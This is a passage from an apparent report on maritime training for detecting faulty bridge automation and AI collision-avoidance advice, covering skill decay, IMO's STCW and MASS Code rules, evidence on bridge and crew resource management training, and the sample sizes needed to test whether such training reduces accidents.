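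*Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Salazar, 2020), a follow-up study of 66 officers at the end of their first tour, found almost the same spread of scores, but this time experience and proficiency were unrelated. Most of these officers had stood no watch in the previous 90 days, so skill decay may have erased some of the advantage of experience, but the sample is too small to tell.

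An officer who once fixed positions confidently may need only an afternoon's refresher, but one who never learned needs a proper course. For the second officer, a short refresher may hide the gap without closing it. The only sure way for a shipowner to tell them apart is to test officers when they finish training and again months later.

### Does AI assistance make it worse?

An autopilot takes over steering, while a collision-avoidance adviser takes over some of the judgement. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that help with judgement could be more damaging to skills. Their examples are radiologists and surgeons. Thinking skills fade faster than physical ones, and AI assistants do part of the thinking, so users get less practice even though they still do the job every day. Users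 have no reason to notice the decline because their results stay good. Trainees who always have the assistant may never build the skill.

Each step is plausible, but in 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Some has since appeared in medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish colonoscopy centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not a randomised experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The result is still a reason to take the argument seriously on ships, where an officer could easily work out a manoeuvre before looking at the adviser's recommendation.

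### Which traditional skills to keep

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era*, the Newcastle study of the two videos, calls paper chartwork and celestial navigation (finding the ship's position from the sun and stars) "outdated" parts of the syllabus. It cites earlier research, including cadets' complaints that their courses do not prepare them for modern ships, but its own experiment tested neither skill.

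Shaw, writing for the Royal Institute of Navigation, takes the opposite view and concludes that mariners must sharpen their traditional skills. Ships have fewer electronic backups than aircraft, and interference with satellite navigation is now common in several regions. In trials on ships of Trinity House, the English lighthouse authority, weak jamming produced a slowly growing position error that eventually altered a ship's course without any alarm.

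The two sides are partly talking about different skills. The argument for keeping manual skills in case of satellite interference is strongest for coastal methods such as radar ranges, visual bearings, parallel indexing and dead reckoning. Kerbrat and Pietraszkiewicz observe that satellite disruption often occurs where radar and visual fixes work well. The Newcastle study contains no evidence against these methods.

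Officers need to practise plotting fixes on whatever chart their ship uses, and paper matters mainly on ships that still carry it. One morning at anchor, with GPS working, the Horyzont II's students plotted radar fixes on the ECDIS that were well away from the ship's actual position. They had rounded or mistyped ranges and bearings and marked the crossing points wrongly, and they could have made most of these mistakes on paper too. *Celestial Navigation as the Emergency GNSS Backup* (2024) describes the ECDIS tools for plotting such fixes as awkward but reliable, and very efficient for trained users.

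The case for the sextant, which measures the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, is narrower. Leclerc and Obeng, in *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills* (June 2026), value it because it is immune to cyberattack. They put a highly skilled navigator's accuracy at about 460 metres, which is ample in mid-ocean but far too coarse in a strait. The sextant also needs a clear sky and horizon.

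Leclerc and Obeng's results suggest that few crews could rely on the sextant today. They visited ships in port and tested 34 seafarers, from cadets to captains, all of whom said they had been trained on the instrument. Only one could name all nine labelled parts, and everyone declined to adjust a real sextant. Scores were not clearly related to rank, age, years at sea or how often people said they used a sextant. The correlations are too weak to support Leclerc and Obeng's suggestion that frequent use may dull the skill. Naming parts is a poor test of whether someone can fix a position, and people may have declined the practical task because they were busy or embarrassed.

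Checking the compass against the sun is a small part of celestial navigation that deserves a better defence than it usually gets. An officer can compare the sun's compass bearing with its calculated bearing to find the compass error, even far from land. This check would expose the gyrocompass fault that most of the Newcastle participants missed. The current review of STCW has not settled how much of the rest of celestial navigation to teach, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*.

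### Practising on board

The best time to practise manual fixes is when GPS is working, because the officer can check them against the GPS position. On a coastal watch, the officer can plot a radar or visual fix before looking at the ECDIS position, then explain any difference. Someone should review the results, because an officer who repeats a faulty method every day gets quicker at it without correcting it. The students' errors at anchor were found only after the watch.

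Officers also need to practise keeping track of what comes next, since the pilots did worst at this. Before each change of course, the officer can state the new heading, which light or buoy should appear, and on which side. This takes seconds and requires no equipment. In open water, the officer can also extend the manual steering test, which STCW already requires once a watch, to ten minutes of hand steering.

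Practising manual navigation takes attention away from the real watch. Students on the Horyzont II had their own radars, with a separate antenna, and a duty officer and the master supervised them. Merchant ships rarely have spare equipment like this, so one officer should practise while another keeps the watch, in daylight, with light traffic and plenty of sea room. The Manawanui's crew were right to postpone a breakdown drill when the ship was close to a reef.

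Officers can practise manual navigation by covering one display. The satellite receiver should stay on, because it also feeds the AIS and other equipment, and switching it off would create a real fault. Afterwards, the officer of the watch should check every mode and alarm setting that anyone has changed, because a setting left wrong may cause the kind of error the drill was meant to prevent.

Close-range emergencies are best practised in a simulator. After the 2018 checks, the Navy told its ships to regularly run "Extremis Extraction" scenarios, in which officers practise avoiding an imminent collision. Navy Times quotes the Navy as saying these scenarios show promise against "decision paralysis", but reports no results.

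The right interval between refreshers for officers is still largely guesswork. The 1971 pilots had lost significant thinking skill after four months, so four months is too long, but that result doesn't show what interval would be short enough. Cunha and Dearth describe a US Navy rule under which officers stay current if they have stood a watch within 45 days, need some extra steps after that, and need more after 90 days. They add that aviation researchers generally treat training as current for four to six weeks.

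Based on those figures, a sensible routine would be to take manual fixes on every coastal watch and run a full takeover drill about once a month. An officer returning from three months' leave should do the drill in the first few days, before the ship reaches a narrow channel or an area of known interference.

The Navy may be able to replace this guesswork with data. GAO reports that by 2024 the Navy had compared the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers with their scores in regular ship-handling assessments, which it now holds before any refresher training. Sorting those scores by the number of days since each officer's last watch would give a first estimate of how quickly the skill fades that is based on ships rather than aircraft.

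## What international rules require of training

STCW requires officers to have some of the skills they would use to catch faulty recommendations, such as checking a position by a second method, but it does not require them to practise catching such recommendations. Shipowners are free to ask for more.

### Which rules are binding

Governments that have joined STCW must apply its standards when they certify officers. The STCW Code gives the details. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* explains that part A of the Code is mandatory and part B is recommended guidance. IMO also publishes model courses, which are sample syllabuses that training centres may use or adapt.

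| Document | Who must follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| STCW Convention and Code, part A | Governments that have joined | Minimum standards for certificates and watchkeeping |
| STCW Code, part B | Nobody | Advice on meeting those standards |
| IMO model courses | Nobody | Sample syllabuses |
| MASS Code | Nobody yet, unless a government adopts it for its ships | Autonomous and remotely operated functions |
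| International Safety Management (ISM) Code | Shipping companies | Procedures, drills and training needs |

IMO's model courses are not mandatory, but many governments rely on them when they develop training programmes, IMO's Secretary-General told a February 2026 meeting (*Report to the Maritime Safety Committee*, IMO, 2026). He was also worried that too few experts help to review the courses.

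The courses can lag years behind the rules. In 2010, governments amended the mandatory standard for officers of the watch to strengthen bridge resource management. IMO's training sub-committee did not approve a plan to bring the model course for masters and chief mates into line with that change until its February 2026 meeting. It expects to validate the new version at its 14th session, probably in 2028. A thorough revision must wait until the current review of STCW ends.

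### What officers must demonstrate

For each skill, the STCW Code lists what an officer of the watch must know, how the officer can demonstrate it and how an examiner should judge the result.

Radar training has to include a simulator. Officers learn what makes radar inaccurate, how to recognise false echoes and why relying too heavily on the plotting computer is dangerous. For ECDIS, the electronic chart system, they can demonstrate their skill on a simulator or a training ship. They must know the system's limitations, confirm the ship's position by other means and consider whether the sensors are working properly. Under the standard for position-fixing, they should also check the main method at suitable intervals.

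An officer can demonstrate BRM skills through an approved course, experience on board or simulator training, so simulator practice is optional.

These requirements would help an officer catch a false satellite position. But the standards do not mention software that recommends a manoeuvre. An officer could also meet the requirement to know the dangers of over-reliance by describing them to an examiner, which is much easier than noticing them on watch. Half of the Newcastle participants who had just watched a video about automation bias still missed the drifting heading.

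The simulator standards come closer to requiring such training. A simulator used for compulsory training must reproduce the limitations and possible errors of the equipment, but the Code does not require instructors to introduce an unannounced error during an ordinary watch. Instructors must brief trainees on the objectives beforehand, but they can do so without revealing the fault by setting a general objective, such as keeping a safe watch in coastal traffic.

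### Proving competence every five years

Officers must renew their certificates at least every five years. They usually prove professional competence by time at sea, either 12 months in the previous five years or three months in the previous six months. A government may also accept an approved test, an approved course or equivalent work.

Under the 12-month rule, an officer could work at sea for a year, spend four years ashore and still qualify for renewal. The American pilots described earlier lost significant thinking skills after four months without flying. Recent sea time is better evidence of current skill, but an officer can spend three months watching automation that works perfectly and never have to take over manually.

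STCW requires seafarers to show every five years that they have kept up their basic fire-fighting and survival skills. It has no equivalent check on whether an officer can still recognise a faulty display or navigate without the display.

### More than 400 gaps

IMO is reviewing the whole of STCW, partly because automation has changed the skills that seafarers need. In February 2025 its training sub-committee finished listing more than 400 places where the convention and Code need attention. In the second phase, under way in 2026, governments are drafting amendments, starting with the chapters on deck and engine officers.

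IMO has brought forward its target for completing the review from 2031–2032 to 2029–2030. It has not set a date for adopting the revised text, and training centres will need time after adoption to change their courses. An officer starting training today could easily qualify before any of these changes take effect.

Governments and international organisations sent more than 160 documents on the review to the February 2026 meeting. IMO includes cybersecurity and advanced training technologies among the review's subjects, and a cybersecurity standard could cover false satellite signals. But the meeting report's account of the review singles out no proposal on automation or AI and records no agreed amendment on either. A working group discussed how to close the gaps for deck and engine officers, then passed the drafting to another meeting in March. Its written report is due at the sub-committee's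 next session, which IMO's *Preliminary programme of meetings for 2027* (2026) lists for 22–26 February 2027.

The sub-committee discussed several proposals that affect navigation training. It turned down an Indian proposal for a new competence for ratings who help to keep the navigational watch, because the proposal did not match any agreed gap. It postponed a Russian proposal to amend the simulator standards, which was outside the work planned for that session. Those standards set what simulators must be able to reproduce, so they would be a natural place to require realistic failures of advisory software.

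The most contentious proposals would let cadets replace part of their sea service with simulator training. The United States, Japan, Israel and a group including Brazil submitted draft amendments on this. Supporters said simulators can expose cadets to more types of ship and more emergencies. Others replied that officers develop professional judgement at sea, and India argued that a change would be premature without robust evidence. The sub-committee noted the disagreement and sent the proposals to the working group.

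Simulators are the safest place to practise with dangerous failures, but cadets also need to know what normal operation looks like at sea. A cadet who has rarely seen a current push a ship sideways may confuse its effect with spoofing. Training could add simulator practice with failures without reducing sea time.

Any new requirement will also compete for space in the syllabus. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, warned the meeting not to underestimate the combined effect of so many additional competences on seafarers. Requiring a few unannounced faults in existing simulator exercises would be easier to accommodate than requiring another course.

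### What the MASS Code adds

The MASS Code deals much more directly with people supervising automation. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032.

Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), crew members and remote operators who manage the ship's autonomous functions should be able to:

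- understand and interpret what the system reports
- supervise it and, as appropriate, verify its decisions
- intervene or override it if necessary

Bridge automation software should let officers check the accuracy of its output at any time. The override for an autonomous navigation system should be simple to operate, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

These provisions place some of the burden on designers. Even a well-trained officer can't verify a recommendation if the display hides the data behind it. But the Code does not specify how often people should detect a wrong decision or how to test them.

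It also calls for "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but gives no figure. Masters said they needed about three minutes in an emergency, but a designer who allowed only that long would be assuming that someone had already noticed the problem.

The Code's training provisions are similarly general. Crew members should receive additional training in the ship's systems, and there should be evidence that they can operate them as their duties require. Where the ship uses a remote operations centre, the crew and the remote operators should train together for emergencies and system failures. The Code sets out no equivalent failure drill for crews without a remote centre, although the company must still prepare contingency plans.

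IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) describes a three-step plan for training and certification. Governments started with general provisions in the voluntary Code, will develop guidance as they gain experience with it, and will then write mandatory training standards. Saudi Arabia proposed that the Code cover human-automation interaction, but the committee put that off until the second step.

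The committee is expected to agree a framework for gathering this experience at its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

### Why an AI adviser may fall outside the Code

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by the general provisions of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service. For the Code to apply, a ship must also have systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, and the government whose flag it flies must decide that following the existing rules would be impracticable or insufficient.

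A conventional cargo ship with a collision-avoidance adviser could fail the last two tests, because the officer still decides what to do and carries out the manoeuvre, and the ordinary watchkeeping rules still work. According to the Code's preamble, "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS".

There is an argument on the other side. The preamble includes technology that augments the crew's work as well as technology that replaces it. The Code defines autonomous equipment as equipment designed and verified to determine "control actions" without human intervention, and these actions include analysing information and making decisions. An advisory system analyses information by itself and arguably makes a provisional decision.

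Taken literally, though, that definition could also cover the ordinary radar computer that calculates CPA, which governments can hardly have intended. The more natural reading is that a system that only gives advice does not make a ship a MASS. A system that also steers around traffic is more likely to do so, even with a full crew on board, because the Code applies to individual autonomous functions.

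In 2026, Avikus described HiNAS Control both as a system that navigates without crew intervention and as one that supports the crew. Different rules could therefore apply under each description, and the ship's flag government would need to look at what the system does on board.

Officers who use advisory software have to judge its recommendations many times a voyage, but the rules written for supervising such software may not apply to their ship. If those rules don't apply, the officers would have only the general STCW standards and whatever their company requires.

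### Course certificates and assessed performance

Since 1995 the STCW Code has been based on competence, so governments are supposed to certify what officers can do. In practice, much of the evidence employers see is a certificate for completing an approved course. The Priscilla's officers had all taken an ECDIS course but could not use the system safely.

A course certificate from several years ago is weak evidence of whether an officer will notice a fault on an ordinary watch. Certificates are still useful because a port inspector can check one in a minute and an officer can take it to another employer. Missing courses can also be a warning, as they were on the Manawanui.

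Watching the officer perform provides better evidence if the exercise is fair, but it costs more, and the result depends on the scenario and the examiner. As the scoring example showed, five planted faults are too few to rate one officer reliably. For now, it makes sense to keep certificates as the minimum qualification and use performance in exercises to decide what officers practise next.

Two recent pieces of industry research support more realistic training, though neither tested it. The Nautical Institute's *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward* (September 2026) is the first report from STEER, a project on how technology affects seafarers. It includes a review of 471 maritime casualties between 2005 and 2025. The reviewers identified technology as the direct cause of 35 of them, about 7%. They found safety management failures in 89% of those 35 and inadequate resourcing in 77%,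 according to The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026), a release from the Institute.

Those percentages correspond to 31 and 27 cases. They suggest that companies should look beyond the individual officer, but investigators often find management failures after an accident, whatever caused it. The figures would be more informative if compared with the same percentages for the other 436 casualties.

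The more useful finding for trainers is that people misused, misunderstood or ignored the technology more often than the hardware broke, so training that deals only with equipment breakdowns would miss much of the problem. The STEER report identifies realistic training and familiarisation with the particular ship as important.

The other research comes from the consultancy Thetius, which produced two reports for OneOcean in October 2026. Thetius surveyed and interviewed masters, officers, training staff and managers ashore. It concluded that seafarers may look highly qualified on paper but are often significantly underprepared in practice, according to ITLN's *Seafarer training falls behind modern needs* (2026).

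OneOcean sells training through its Ocean Learning Platform, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible and fits the Priscilla case and the US Navy's tests. But surveys and interviews mainly measure how prepared people think they and their colleagues are. An owner who wants to know whether officers can catch a faulty recommendation has to test them.

### What an owner can require now

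Owners can train officers to detect faulty recommendations without waiting for new IMO rules. The ISM Code, which is mandatory for most international shipping, already requires companies to familiarise crew members with their duties, identify the training they need, provide it and run emergency drills. A company that installs an advisory system on the bridge can reasonably treat detecting its errors as one of those training needs.

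Before standing a first watch with the adviser, each officer should have to show a colleague how it works on that ship. The officer could point out which position source it uses, find its closest point of approach (CPA) limit, disconnect it and change from track control to hand steering. This would take perhaps 20 minutes and would be better evidence than a signed checklist that the officer knows the system. The officer should repeat the relevant parts after any software update that changes the advice or the display.

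The company's written procedures can set out when to cross-check the adviser, when to call the master and who may change the adviser's limits. They should also make clear that officers may reject its advice without first proving it wrong, because an officer who expects to justify every rejection to the office may wait too long to turn.

Owners can also use the MASS Code when buying equipment, even for ships it does not cover. A purchase contract could require an immediate, independent override and a display of the data behind each recommendation. The owner should also ask for a list of known failures and for recordings that instructors can replay in a simulator, since these are easier to obtain before signing the contract than after an accident.

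Testing every officer thoroughly would take a lot of simulator time. Suppose an owner has 40 ships, each with two alternating crews, and each crew has three watchkeeping officers. That makes 240 officers. The set of ten watches described earlier takes nearly 11 hours per officer, or about 2,600 simulator hours in total. One simulator running eight hours a day, 250 days a year, provides only 2,000 hours.

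It would take less time to give each officer one watch with one unannounced fault. Each session would last 65 minutes, including the briefing and debriefing, for a total of 260 hours. If half of the officers noticed the fault, the owner would know the fleet's detection rate to within about six percentage points, but would learn little about any individual officer.

Officers will talk to each other, so the owner should use several kinds of fault. If 60 officers faced each of four kinds, the margin of error for each kind would be about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a large weakness, such as few officers catching poor advice when most catch a false satellite position. Adding a fault-free watch for every officer would double the time to 520 hours, but would show how often officers reject sound advice or raise the alarm needlessly.

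Before the test, the owner should promise that a missed fault will lead to more practice and that no one will lose a contract over it. Otherwise officers will have a good reason to find out which faults are coming, and the results will reflect how well they prepared for the test.

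## Whether training reduces accidents

No study appears to link training in automation failures to the number of ship accidents. The closest evidence comes from teamwork courses, the US Navy's reforms after its 2017 collisions, and aviation, but most of it does not count accidents.

People who evaluate training usually follow a scheme that Kirkpatrick set out in 1976, which separates four outcomes: whether officers like a course, learn from it, behave differently at work afterwards and have fewer accidents. Success on one does not guarantee success on the next. An officer could enjoy a day on spoofing, answer every question about it a month later and still not take a radar range on the next coastal passage. Taking more ranges prevents an accident only if one of them exposes a fault that would have put the ship aground. The Newcastle and Istanbul briefings changed what seafarers did in a simulator,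 but nobody tracked those seafarers at sea afterwards.

### Bridge resource management

Evaluations of BRM courses have been discouraging. In *An evaluation of the effectiveness of bridge resource management training*, O'Connor (2011) compared 142 US Navy officers who had taken the Navy's course with 24 who had not. The course had 14 hours of classes and 20 hours in a simulator. On a ten-question test on topics such as fatigue, stress and decision making, the trained officers averaged 55% and the untrained officers 50%. The two groups also hardly differed in their attitudes to stress, communication and command, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

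With only 24 untrained officers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The gap in knowledge was 0.44 standard deviations, not far below the average of 0.59 that O'Connor cites from four studies of similar training, mostly for aircrew. The officers also weren't randomly assigned, and most of the test covered topics that the course did not explicitly teach. O'Connor sees those omissions as a flaw in the course. The Navy had adapted it from civilian BRM training, which came from airline courses, without first finding out what its own officers needed to learn.

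A later experiment at the German Naval Academy had a better design. Of six successive courses for junior officers, three included five days of classes in bridge resource management (BRM) and three kept the usual timetable. Each of the 117 officers then commanded a boat in a real exercise on the Flensburg Firth, while observers who did not know which officers had taken the classes rated each one.

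The trained officers found their classes more interesting and relevant than the other group found theirs. They also learned a little, with their average on a knowledge test rising from 14.2 to 17.4 out of 50 while the other group's stayed just under 14. But their attitudes did not change, and they were no better than the untrained officers at leading, cooperating, making decisions or keeping track of the situation. They averaged 4.1 out of 5 for completing the task, against 4.3 for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

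The exercise was easy enough that most officers did well without the classes, so there was little room for improvement. But the researchers mainly blamed the content of the classes, which taught general principles instead of particular actions in particular situations. That fits the Berlin finding that practice with one kind of failure helps little with another. A lecture on the dangers of over-reliance would probably have just as little effect on whether officers check a satellite position.

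The shipping company Maersk reported fewer accidents after introducing bridge resource management (BRM) training in 1994. O'Connor cites a 1998 conference paper in which Byrdorf reported that, between 1992 and 1996, casualties fell from one per 30 ship-years to one per 90 and insurance premiums fell by 15%. (A ship-year is one ship operating for one year.) There was no comparison group of ships without the training.

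For a fleet of 90 ships, those rates would mean three casualties in the first year and one in the second. If the underlying risk had not changed, at most one of the four casualties would fall in the second year about 31% of the time by chance. Maersk's fleet may have been larger, which would make chance a less likely explanation, but newer ships or other safety measures could still account for the fall. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) had already warned airlines that accidents are so rare that a single one can greatly change the rate, so a fall within one organisation is not valid evidence that crew training works.

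### The US Navy after 2017

Before the 2017 collisions, US Navy officers received 174 hours of ship-driving training early in their careers. The Navy planned to raise this to 535 hours from 2021, and to spend more than $467 million on new courses and simulators up to 2025, according to GAO. The Navy had little experience of measuring the effects of such changes. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course with software that new officers studied aboard their first ship. This saved about $50 million a year, but the Navy had no measure of its effect on the officers' performance. It returned to classroom and simulator training in late 2010.

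GAO found in 2019 that the Navy was still poorly prepared to judge its training. The Navy did not collect opinions from officers across the fleet, and it planned to stop its independent ship-handling checks after 2021. The first graduates of the expanded course would not finish their first sea assignment until 2024. Senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether the changes had made commanding officers better at driving ships, presumably because a new officer takes about that long to reach command.

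By July 2019, examiners had tested another 38 officers, none of whom had taken the new courses, and found them no better than those tested in 2018. Navy officials said the only change these officers had experienced was a greater awareness of the importance of safe ship-driving. The sample is small, but if 17 deaths and the attention that followed did not measurably improve skill, a shipowner's safety circular is unlikely to improve it much.

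The Navy has since carried out all four of GAO's recommendations. It surveys officers about how well their courses prepared them and assesses how more than 1,500 of them a year perform as officer of the deck. These assessments can show whether officers handle ships better in a simulator, but GAO does not report any effect on accidents.

Accident counts do not settle whether training reduces accidents. The Naval Safety Command recorded 11 of the most serious accidents afloat in financial years 2015 to 2017 and 40 in 2018 to 2024, so the average rose from just under four a year to nearly six. These accidents cause a death, a permanent disability or more than $2.5 million in damage, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Afloat Accident Rate Hits Decade High, Led by MSC* (2024). Part of the recent rise came from Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's support ships.

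The rise in the count is poor evidence that the training backfired. The counts include more than collisions and groundings, the numbers are small enough for the rise to be chance, and few officers had taken the full set of new courses for most of the period. A fall would have been equally poor evidence that the training worked.

### Teamwork and recovery training in aviation

Aviation researchers have many more studies to draw on, and their results are better for the first three outcomes. In *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management (CRM), the training from which BRM developed. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but did not measure accidents. An earlier review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), started from the premise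 that the training's true impact "has yet to be determined".

*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined accidents in US naval aviation, where every aviator takes this training once a year. Most aviators thought the training useful, but the rate of serious accidents did not change significantly between 1997 and 2007 for either tactical jets or helicopters. Of the 238 accidents in those years, 69% involved at least one failure of crew coordination, compared with 56% in an earlier study covering 1990 to 1996.

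The flat accident rate is weaker evidence against the training than it seems, because the Navy had introduced the training in the late 1980s and its aviators were already taking it when the study period began. Even if the training had prevented a third of all accidents every year, the rate would still have been flat. The study had no untrained squadrons or years for comparison, and O'Connor and colleagues say that withholding the training to create a comparison group would have been unethical.

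An analysis of commercial aviation up to 2013 found more encouraging results. The rate of accidents and incidents linked to poor crew coordination rose after the first government policies on this training, then fell significantly after later ones. But aircraft and their warning systems also improved over those decades, and the analysis cannot separate their effect from that of the training.

Upset-recovery training is closer to manual fallback. In an "upset", an aircraft gets into an unexpected attitude and the pilot may lose control. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) tested student pilots in a real aerobatic aeroplane. One group had ten hours of classes and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator. Another had the same classes, five hours on Flight Simulator and an average of two and a half hours in a centrifuge that reproduced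 the forces of flight. A third had no such training. The students closed their eyes while a safety pilot upset the aeroplane, then opened them and tried to recover.

| Upset | Desktop group | Centrifuge group | Untrained group | Smallest loss in safety-pilot training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 565 ft | 600 ft | 728 ft | 220 ft |
| Nose low, upside down | 949 ft | 885 ft | 1,069 ft | 350 ft |

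Both trained groups lost significantly less height than the untrained group in these two upsets. In the two nose-high upsets, most differences in height lost were too small to be conclusive. The centrifuge added little overall, although motion sickness had halved the planned time in it.

Leland and colleagues' study is good evidence that simulator practice can carry over to real equipment. But the training closed only a sixth to a third of the gap between the untrained students and the best recovery by a pilot accustomed to such flying. The study did not measure accidents, and it tested the students within weeks of training.

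Other experiments on upset training found less benefit. Gawron and Jones (2002), in *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report*, tested 40 airline pilots in five groups of eight, whose backgrounds ranged from no upset training to practice in a specially equipped aircraft. All 40 recovered from an upset caused by wind shear, but few knew how to use bank to recover when the nose was too high. Leland and colleagues report that the five groups did not differ significantly across the eight upsets. With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

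### Gains reported from AI watchkeeping

AI watchkeeping tools record every approach to a port, so managers can coach captains using data from their own approaches. Seaspan did this with Orca AI's recordings and also recognised its best performers. The Maritime Executive reports "immediate safety improvements" but doesn't say how they were measured or what they were compared with.

Detailed feedback on captains' own ship-handling may well have produced the improvements, since it is a sensible way to learn, but other things could have produced them too. The ships also had new equipment, and its alerts may have helped even captains who ignored the feedback. Captains in the early trials may have been unusually keen, and Torsten Pedersen, who helped run the programme, thinks motivation is essential.

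Some of the risky patterns came from harbour pilots' decisions, and the data led to discussions with the pilots. If the pilots changed how they brought ships in, approaches would have become safer even if the captains did nothing differently. A ship that moves from a crowded strait to an ocean route will also have fewer close passes, whoever is on the bridge. And if managers coach captains after a bad month, the next month will usually look better even without the coaching, because bad months are partly due to bad luck.

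A trial can also mislead when the vendor's system both advises the officer and counts the close calls, because a fishing boat that it never detects won't appear in the count. The figures could improve while officers missed the failures that this training is meant to expose. An owner should choose the measure before the trial starts, and check the counts against radar recordings or a visual review of a sample of passages.

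A company with 100 ships could run a much fairer test at little extra cost. It could fit the equipment to all of them, draw lots to choose 50 whose captains receive coaching at once, and start coaching the rest six months later. Comparing the two groups over those six months would separate the effect of the coaching from that of the equipment. Because the groups are chosen by lot, differences in routes and motivation would tend to even out.

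### How large an accident trial would have to be

The same trial could not show whether coaching or fault training prevents accidents, because 100 ships have too few of them. Suppose that a ship has one relevant accident, meaning one that the training might have prevented, every 200 years. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, and will accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of ship-years they need in each group is about:

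n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ is the yearly accident rate without training, 0.005, and λ₂ is the rate with it, 0.0035. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power:

n = 7.84 × 0.0085 / 0.0015² ≈ 29,600

With 1,000 ships in each group, the trial would take nearly 30 years. By the end, the researchers would expect about 148 accidents without the training and 104 with it.

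The formula assumes that accidents happen independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process), that the groups are the same size and differ only in their training, and that the benefit does not fade. These assumptions are all optimistic. Officers change ships and would take their training into the untrained group. If accidents clustered on badly run ships, making the variance of the counts 50% larger than the formula assumes, the trial would need 50% more ship-years.

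Counting every accident would require an even larger study. In the casualty review by The Nautical Institute described earlier, technology directly caused about 7% of cases. If the relevant accidents were 7% of the total, preventing 30% of them would cut all accidents by only about 2%, and each group would need more than 450,000 ship-years. Investigators would therefore have to pick out the relevant accidents without knowing which ships had trained officers, because their judgements could favour the training if they knew.

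| Event counted | Events without training | Reduction | Ship-years per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant accident | 1 in 200 ship-years | 30% | 29,600 |
| Relevant accident | 1 in 200 ship-years | 50% | 9,400 |
| Near miss | 1 in 10 ship-years | 30% | 1,500 |
| Near miss | 1 in each ship-year | 30% | 150 |

All the rates in the table are illustrative, but they show why researchers turn to near misses.

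### Near misses and surprise tests

If each ship had one relevant near miss a year, a trial with 75 ships in each group would take two years. But near-miss figures usually depend on people reporting them. A course that teaches officers to notice faults and speak up should increase the number of reports, so a successful course could appear to make ships more dangerous.

A computer could use recorded data to count how often a ship passed within half a mile of another or came too close to shallow water. But a half-mile pass is routine in some straits and alarming in mid-ocean, so the limits would have to vary with the place. Captains who know the limits may also take long detours to stay outside them. Nobody has shown that a 30% fall in close passes would bring a 30% fall in collisions.

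Unannounced faults in a simulator measure the skill more directly. By the earlier calculation for a delayed Newcastle test, about 90 officers in each group could be enough to detect a rise in recognition from 30% to 50%. The instructor also knows when the fault began and what evidence the officer could see, which is rarely the case for a near miss at sea. The drawback is that officers know they are being watched, even when they don't expect a fault.

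To check how well simulator tests predict behaviour at sea, researchers could follow several hundred officers after a test and see whether those who caught the fault also took more independent fixes and had fewer close passes on similar routes. A strong relationship would make the test more useful for choosing what officers should practise. It would not prove that training prevents accidents, because careful officers may do well both in the simulator and at sea whether or not they took a course.

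For now, a sensible trial would randomly assign officers to the training, give all of them a surprise test some months later and record their cross-checks at sea. Shipowners could also pool their accident records, which might eventually be enough to show whether the training reduces accidents.

### Better equipment and more people

Some of the money for such training might prevent more accidents if owners spent it on equipment or crew instead. A well-designed automatic check works on every watch, and its effect does not fade after three months as the effect of training can. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could have rejected position data that the receiver had marked as invalid. On the Priscilla, a second person on the bridge or a working watch alarm might have roused the officer long before he chose the wrong gap.

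Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous faults, and officers notice 30% of them without training and 50% with it, the rates used in the calculation above. Suppose also that a new automatic check reveals 60 of the faults (an invented figure) clearly enough for every officer to act.

| Measures in place | Faults left for officers to notice | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 70 |
| Training only | 100 | 50 |
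| Automatic check only | 40 | 28 |
| Both | 40 | 20 |

On these figures, the check prevents twice as many misses as the training. Training is still worthwhile because it cuts the remaining misses from 28 to 20.

The assumption that officers will act on the warning is weak. At Newcastle, most people who had not already noticed the compass drifting never reacted to the cross-track alarm. An alarm that had a distinctive sound and also showed which two sources disagreed might have worked better, but simply adding alarms could make the problem worse.

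More staff would help most when an officer is alone, tired or distracted. A second person helps less if both look at the same screen. On the Manawanui, the officer and supervisor both misdiagnosed the problem. Staffing also affects how much practice officers get. In 17 of 24 group discussions with GAO, naval officers said some colleagues got more ship-driving experience than others before qualifying. The Navy now plans to assign new officers to ships that will be operational for 15 of their first 18 months aboard. In GAO's later review of naval careers, most officers thought specialising would prepare them better than the Navy's generalist path.

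Design cannot remove every fault. The detection program tested on the White Rose of Drachs missed the slow spoofing attack, and comparing sensors will not reveal when the automation gives poor advice based on accurate data. Better equipment also makes faults rarer, and people are worse at noticing rare events. If officers with the automatic check noticed only 20% of the 40 remaining faults instead of 30%, they would miss 32.

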